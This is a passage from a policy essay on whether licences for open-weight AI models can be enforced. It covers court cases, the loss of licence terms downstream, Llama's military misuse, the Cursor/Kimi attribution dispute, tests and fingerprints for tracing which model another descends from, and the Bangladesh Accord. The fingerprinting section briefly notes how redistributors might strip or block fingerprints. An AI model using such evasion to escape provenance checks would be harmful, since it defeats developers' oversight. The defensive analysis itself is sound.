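The most serious challenge to these licences comes from *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, by the American legal scholars Henderson and Lemley (2024). A licence is permission to do something that the owner could otherwise forbid. Copyright normally lets software owners forbid copying, but it protects human expression, not procedures, and a model's weights are billions of numbers that a training program set automatically. Henderson and Lemley conclude that developers probably have no copyright in them. If that is right, a user who ignores the licence is doing nothing that needs permission.

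The developer could still sue for breach of contract, but Henderson and Lemley see two obstacles. Under a doctrine called preemption, some American courts refuse to enforce contract terms that forbid copying what copyright law leaves free to copy. A contract also binds only those who agreed to it, and many downstream users never did. Henderson and Lemley expect little help from laws against computer hacking or bypassing digital locks. Clauses that forbid using a model to build a competitor also face problems under antitrust law.

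Defenders of the licences can cite *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). Matthew Zeidenberg bought a telephone directory on disc and put the listings online, although the licence in the box limited the disc to non-commercial use. The appeals court assumed that copyright did not protect the listings but enforced the licence anyway, because a contract, unlike copyright, restricts only its parties. In 2022 another appeals court took a narrower view, holding that copyright law preempted a claim by the lyrics site Genius that Google had copied its transcriptions in breach of its terms. A ban on military use is easier to defend against preemption than a ban on copying, because copyright law doesn't regulate what people use a work for.

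Open-source developers have a precedent in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), where a company had copied free model-railway software without keeping the notices its licence required. The court held that keeping the notices was a condition of the permission to copy, so copying without them infringed copyright even though the software was free. The ruling depends on someone owning a copyright. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes that courts accept copyright in source code, but that there is still no settled precedent for model weights.

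Even an undisputed copyright might not help enforce the terms that matter most for safety. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), players of an online game used a forbidden program that played for them. The court held that they had broken their contract but had not infringed copyright, because the rule had nothing to do with copying or distributing the game. By the same reasoning, a redistributor that removes Meta's attribution notice might infringe copyright, but an army that uses Llama to plan an attack might only break a contract, and only if it had agreed to one.

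Other countries may offer different grounds. In March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court considered a case about an app that had copied the structure and parameters of a model that turns selfies into cartoons, made by Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. China IP Law Update's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* reports that the court refused copyright protection but found unfair competition, because Douyin had invested heavily in the model and its rival had used it without permission. This helps a developer against a commercial competitor, but it is less clear that it would help against someone who breaks a safety term without competing with anyone.

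European courts have been considering the different question of whether weights contain other people's works. According to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*, a Munich court has held that they can, while London's High Court has held that they do not. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* reports a similar Munich ruling in July 2026. The Munich rulings help songwriters, but they don't make the developer an owner of the weights.

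### What happens to the terms downstream

It is easier to measure whether redistributors pass on licence terms than whether a court would make them do so. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, took the 9,112 Hugging Face models with more than 20 "likes" and searched GitHub, the main site for sharing software, for Python programs that mentioned them. They parsed each program and kept only those whose code ran a model, which left about 136,000 projects using 6,999 models. They then scanned each project for licence files and compared the terms with those of the model's licence.

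In 35.5% of the 362,424 links between a model and a project, the model had restrictions that the project's licence dropped. AI-specific licences, such as Llama's and the RAILs, accounted for most of these cases. When a model had an AI-specific licence, the project kept one in only 0.4% of links, compared with 25.3% for copyleft licences, which require modified software to stay open. Open-source programmers have known copyleft for decades, so unfamiliarity with AI-specific licences probably explains part of the difference.

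The 35.5% does not mean that a third of projects broke a rule about use. A project can put its own code under any licence as long as it includes the model's terms, and a program that fetches the model from Hugging Face when it runs might never redistribute the weights. Jewitt and colleagues applied two older sets of compatibility rules to the same links, and these flagged only 1.1% and 3.2%, largely because they don't cover AI-specific licences. Choosing a different licence for the project could fix 86.4% of the conflicts.

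*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which traced families of models on Hugging Face, likewise found that licences tend to change from restrictive to permissive as people adapt a model.

The contract argument is weaker if the first redistributor leaves out the licence, because American courts generally enforce online terms only if the user had reasonable notice of them. People who download from that redistributor, and those who download from them in turn, have not agreed to the licence. The developer keeps a claim against the first redistributor, if the developer can identify it.

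Large hosts are better at displaying the terms but do not promise to enforce them. Databricks, for example, lists the licence and usage policy of each Llama model it serves and tells customers that compliance is their responsibility.

### Llama in Chinese military research

Meta's licence forbids military use and espionage. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported that six Chinese researchers had built a military assistant called ChatBIT on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. Some of the six worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. The researchers' paper described using ChatBIT to gather intelligence and support operational decisions, and proposed later uses in strategic planning and command. Two researchers at a state aircraft maker described using Llama 2 in work on electronic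 warfare.

Meta replied that any use by the Chinese army was "unauthorized" and against its policy. Its vice president of AI research doubted that the project had achieved much, since it had added only about 100,000 military dialogue records. Pomfret and Pang could not confirm what ChatBIT could do or whether anyone had put it into service.

The researchers published what they had done, so the breach was easy to detect. But Meta was unlikely to collect damages from a Chinese military institute. Ending the licence would only have required the institute to delete its copy, and Meta could not have checked whether it did. *Beyond the Binary* argues that such gaps in enforcement make the availability of the weights a more pressing concern than the legal restrictions on them.

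### Cursor and Kimi

The dispute over Composer 2 involved Anysphere, a company that a developer could easily have sued. Anysphere launched the Cursor model in March 2026 without crediting its base model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It acknowledged Kimi only after Moonshot's employees had examined Composer 2 themselves, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* quotes co-founder Aman Sanger calling the omission "a miss".

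According to Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Kimi's public licence lets almost anyone use the model freely, but a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must credit it. Anysphere had announced annualised revenue above $1 billion the previous November, so it was probably over the revenue threshold, and under that licence alone the launch looks like a breach.

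However, Anysphere had obtained Kimi through Fireworks, a company that hosts and trains models. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and called the arrangement an "authorized commercial partnership". Fireworks' commercial licence may have replaced the duty to give credit, or Moonshot may have decided that a prominent customer was worth more than a lawsuit. An outsider cannot tell which without seeing the contract. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the next version, Composer 2.5, also uses Kimi K2.5.

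Publicity did more than any legal remedy in this case. It worked because Anysphere has a reputation among programmers and Moonshot's staff recognised their own model.

### Proving that one model descends from another

A developer without such luck needs a test of ancestry. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, use the fact that each model makes its own characteristic mistakes. From 3,000 multiple-choice questions, they select 40 that the original model answers wrongly, with confidence, and in the same way whatever the order of the options. They also require that an unrelated model seldom gives the same wrong answer. They then put each question to the suspect four times with the options in different positions, and calculate

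*A* = (answers that match the original's) / 160

In one example, a retrained version of a Qwen model gave the same answer as the original on 39 of 40 questions. A different Qwen model matched the original on 10, about as many as guessing among four options would produce.

An older test by Nikolic and colleagues (2025) compares the next word that the two models choose after many prompts, using unrelated models as a control. *Witness Overlap* (2026) re-ran it on 176 models.

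*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of the training data to test whether a suspect model derives from the original developer's model. Models retain recent training examples slightly better than early ones, and developers normally shuffle the examples at random. If the suspect model predicts the later examples in the developer's sequence better than the earlier ones, the pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance. The tester can calculate the exact probability, which would be valuable in court. But the developer needs its training records and may have to send the suspect model millions of tokens, and an outside expert would need to see at least part of the records.

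A developer can also plant a fingerprint in a model before release. In the simplest form, described in *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026), the developer trains the model to answer a secret prompt with a fixed phrase, then tries the prompt on suspected copies. A redistributor might remove the fingerprint by retraining the model, or block prompts that look unnatural, so newer designs spread the fingerprint over many ordinary-looking answers. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) reports that its fingerprint remained readable after merging with other models, which erased several earlier kinds of fingerprint. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) tested another design, PROSE, on three models under 19 conditions each, including retraining and deliberate attacks.

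| Test | Derived models it identified | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Stemma | 87.8% of 98 related pairs | 1%, set by the testers |
| Next-word test, in *Witness Overlap* | 146 of 160 | 1 in 2,400 |
| Training order | All but six of more than 40, each with odds against chance of at least 100 million to one | Exactly calculable |
| PROSE fingerprint | 57 of 57 | 0 of 3 |

These figures come from different sets of models, so they can't be used to rank the tests. When Zhang and colleagues tried the next-word test on their own set, it identified only 19.4% of related pairs at a 1% false-alarm rate, mainly because they had prompted many of the originals and suspects in different formats. PROSE's record on false alarms is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a test that wrongly flagged half of all innocent models would still have a one-in-eight chance of clearing three in a row.

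If a developer used Stemma to screen 10,000 models, of which 100 descended from its own, Stemma would correctly flag about 88 and wrongly flag about 99. That is accurate enough to choose which models to investigate, but not to accuse anybody. Zhang and colleagues warn against using a score as the sole basis for enforcement, and they did not test the method against a redistributor who tries to evade it.

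If the developer does not suspect a particular parent model, the method in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) returns a short list of likely ones. In a test with two true parents among 50 candidates, the list included both 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 models.

Showing that a redistributor's model was built from the developer's model does not prove a breach, since most open-weight licences allow people to build on it. The developer still has to show that the redistributor dropped the licence terms or used the model for something those terms forbid. A secret prompt that identifies the model loses much of its value once the developer reveals it in court, because other redistributors can then block it.

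### Judgments and takedowns

No court appears to have enforced a use restriction in an open-weight licence. At the end of 2024, Henderson and Lemley found that no developer had sought damages or an injunction under its terms, and that the only enforcement had been the suspension of some accounts. They thought Stable Diffusion offered perfect test cases, because its licences forbid harassment and many people had used it to make sexual images of others without consent. The San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that made such images, but on behalf of the public rather than under the licence.

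Takedown notices have been more useful to developers. Under American copyright law, a website that promptly removes material after a copyright complaint avoids liability for hosting it, so it has good reason to comply without asking whether weights are copyrightable. If the uploader objects, the site can restore the file unless the complainant sues within about two weeks. Meta used such a notice in March 2023 against a GitHub project that helped people download leaked weights of the first Llama model.

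Hugging Face's public archive *takedown-notices* lists notices from Stability AI and NovelAI in late 2022, and another from Stability AI in May 2024. In 2022, Stability AI objected to the publication of Stable Diffusion 1.5 by Runway, its partner in the project, but soon withdrew the complaint. A takedown makes a model harder to find, which may be enough to stop casual users, but it leaves every existing copy in place.

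Hosts can also remove models under their own rules, though they may do so inconsistently. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, a Hugging Face co-founder removed one of the Xi models partly because political uses violated the terms of the software behind it. Similar models of Joe Biden stayed up. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that when the model-sharing site Civitai banned models that imitate real people, its users saved them and uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face.

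The developer of an open-weight model still has some influence over companies that want its help. It can refuse a host early access to the next release, or forbid a redistributor to use its trademark, a right that does not depend on copyright in the weights. Neither measure would work against an anonymous uploader or an army.

### When a threat to leave is credible

Most of a signatory's influence over a known contractor or host comes from the threat to take its business elsewhere. The threat is believable only if carrying it out would cost the signatory less than putting up with the breach:

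cost of leaving < cost of staying

Suppose, with invented figures, that a host brings a developer $400 million a year. The host has switched off the developer's misuse classifier for some customers, and the developer expects this to cost it $30 million in lost trust and legal claims. If the developer left, half of the customers would stay with the host and choose another model, costing the developer $200 million. The host can work this out too, so it has little reason to fear termination, even if the contract allows it. If the developer already sold through two other hosts and 95% of the customers would follow it there, leaving would cost only $20 million, and the host would have to take the threat seriously.

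A small threat can be more effective than a large one. For example, withholding the next model from the host for a month might cost the developer $5 million and the host $25 million, so the developer would plausibly do it and could do it again.

Developers often struggle to enforce terms against contractors because they have few alternatives. Four leading developers hired Irregular, which suggests that few firms can do the same work. A developer that drops its testing firm a month before a release has to delay the model or release it with less testing, and releasing it with less testing may break the commitment that the testing was meant to fulfil. Keeping a second firm under contract for a small share of the work costs money every year but makes the threat to drop the first firm believable.

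Cursor shows the same dependence from the customer's side. The Decoder notes that the company relies on models from Anthropic and OpenAI while competing with both, which limits its pricing freedom. Cursor could not easily threaten to leave either supplier until it had its own model, which is one reason Composer was worth building. A supplier can also decide to accept a heavy loss, as Anthropic did in the Pentagon dispute, but a signatory can't count on having the resolve or the money to do so.

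Signatories could also make their threat to leave credible by accepting a rule that requires them to do so. The third party would then gain nothing by pointing out how much leaving would hurt. California's 96-hour rule removes the choice in this way when a licensee disables the hidden marks the state requires. The clothing industry adopted a more ambitious version after a disaster.

### How an agreement bound clothing brands in Bangladesh

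In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. About 200 brands eventually joined, covering more than 1,600 suppliers, according to Covington (2018), the unions' law firm. The brands did not own the factories, so they relied on other companies to carry out their promise of safe buildings, as many AI commitments do.

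Engineers working for the Accord inspected the factories and published the results, along with each factory's progress on repairs. Brands had to require their suppliers to make the repairs by fixed deadlines. If a supplier refused, the brand had to warn it and, if that failed, stop buying from it. The other signatories had to stop too, so the factory could not sell to them instead, and they could not undercut the brand by continuing to use a cheap supplier. Brands also had to agree prices and terms that let suppliers afford the repairs, which was fair because a factory working at the lowest possible price might have had no money for them.

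Unlike most voluntary commitments, the Accord gave parties outside the industry the power to enforce it. The unions had signed it and could take a brand to binding arbitration, which they did twice in 2016. In September 2017 the tribunal ruled that it could hear both claims (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations*, 2018). Freshfields' *Update on Bangladesh Accord and landmark arbitration rulings* treats the decision as confirming that the brands' commitments were binding.

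The unions argued that the two brands had neither made suppliers finish repairs on time nor negotiated terms that made the work affordable, according to IndustriALL, one of the two union federations. Both brands settled before the hearing planned for March 2018. One agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a worker support fund, IndustriALL reported. The repair money is at most about $13,000 a factory, a modest sum for a large brand but more than any AI company is known to have paid for breaking a voluntary safety commitment.

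Because both cases settled, the tribunal never decided whether either brand had broken the Accord. It also kept the brands' names secret, which spared them much of the embarrassment that enforcing a public promise should cause. The first settlement came 17 months after the first claim, which is too slow when a factory has locked exits or a model is attacking computers. But the repair records were public, so the unions did not have to gather all the evidence themselves.

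| Feature | Bangladesh Accord | White House Accord | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection results are public | Yes, for each factory | Not required; reports go to a board committee | In part; some evaluators may publish after a limited delay |
| Signatory must drop a third party that will not comply | Yes | No | No |
| Somebody outside the industry can enforce it | Unions, through arbitration | Nobody | The European Commission, through the AI Act |
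| Signatory must help pay for compliance | Yes | No | Only resources for outside evaluators |

Publication would be the easiest feature to copy, and Transluce's terms with OpenAI already partly provide for it. A duty to drop a failing supplier would be harder while there are so few testing firms and large clouds, because a rule that left every developer without a tester would not last long. A first step could be to give signatories the right to jointly suspend a firm until it fixed the fault, although competition lawyers would want to examine such an arrangement.

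Binding arbitration requires someone to bring claims. The unions had members inside the factories, money for lawyers and a reason to persist. No organisation in AI is in quite the same position. Employees of testing firms and cloud hosts see some breaches, researchers see others, and the public that the promises are meant to protect sees very few. A developer could still give the right to bring claims to a body that represents some of these people, such as a nonprofit evaluator it does not pay, by making that body a party to the commitment.

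The Accord worked on factories that wanted orders. People who redistribute open weights do not need the developer's business, so the developer cannot pressure them by canceling orders, and an arbitrator could not give it that leverage.
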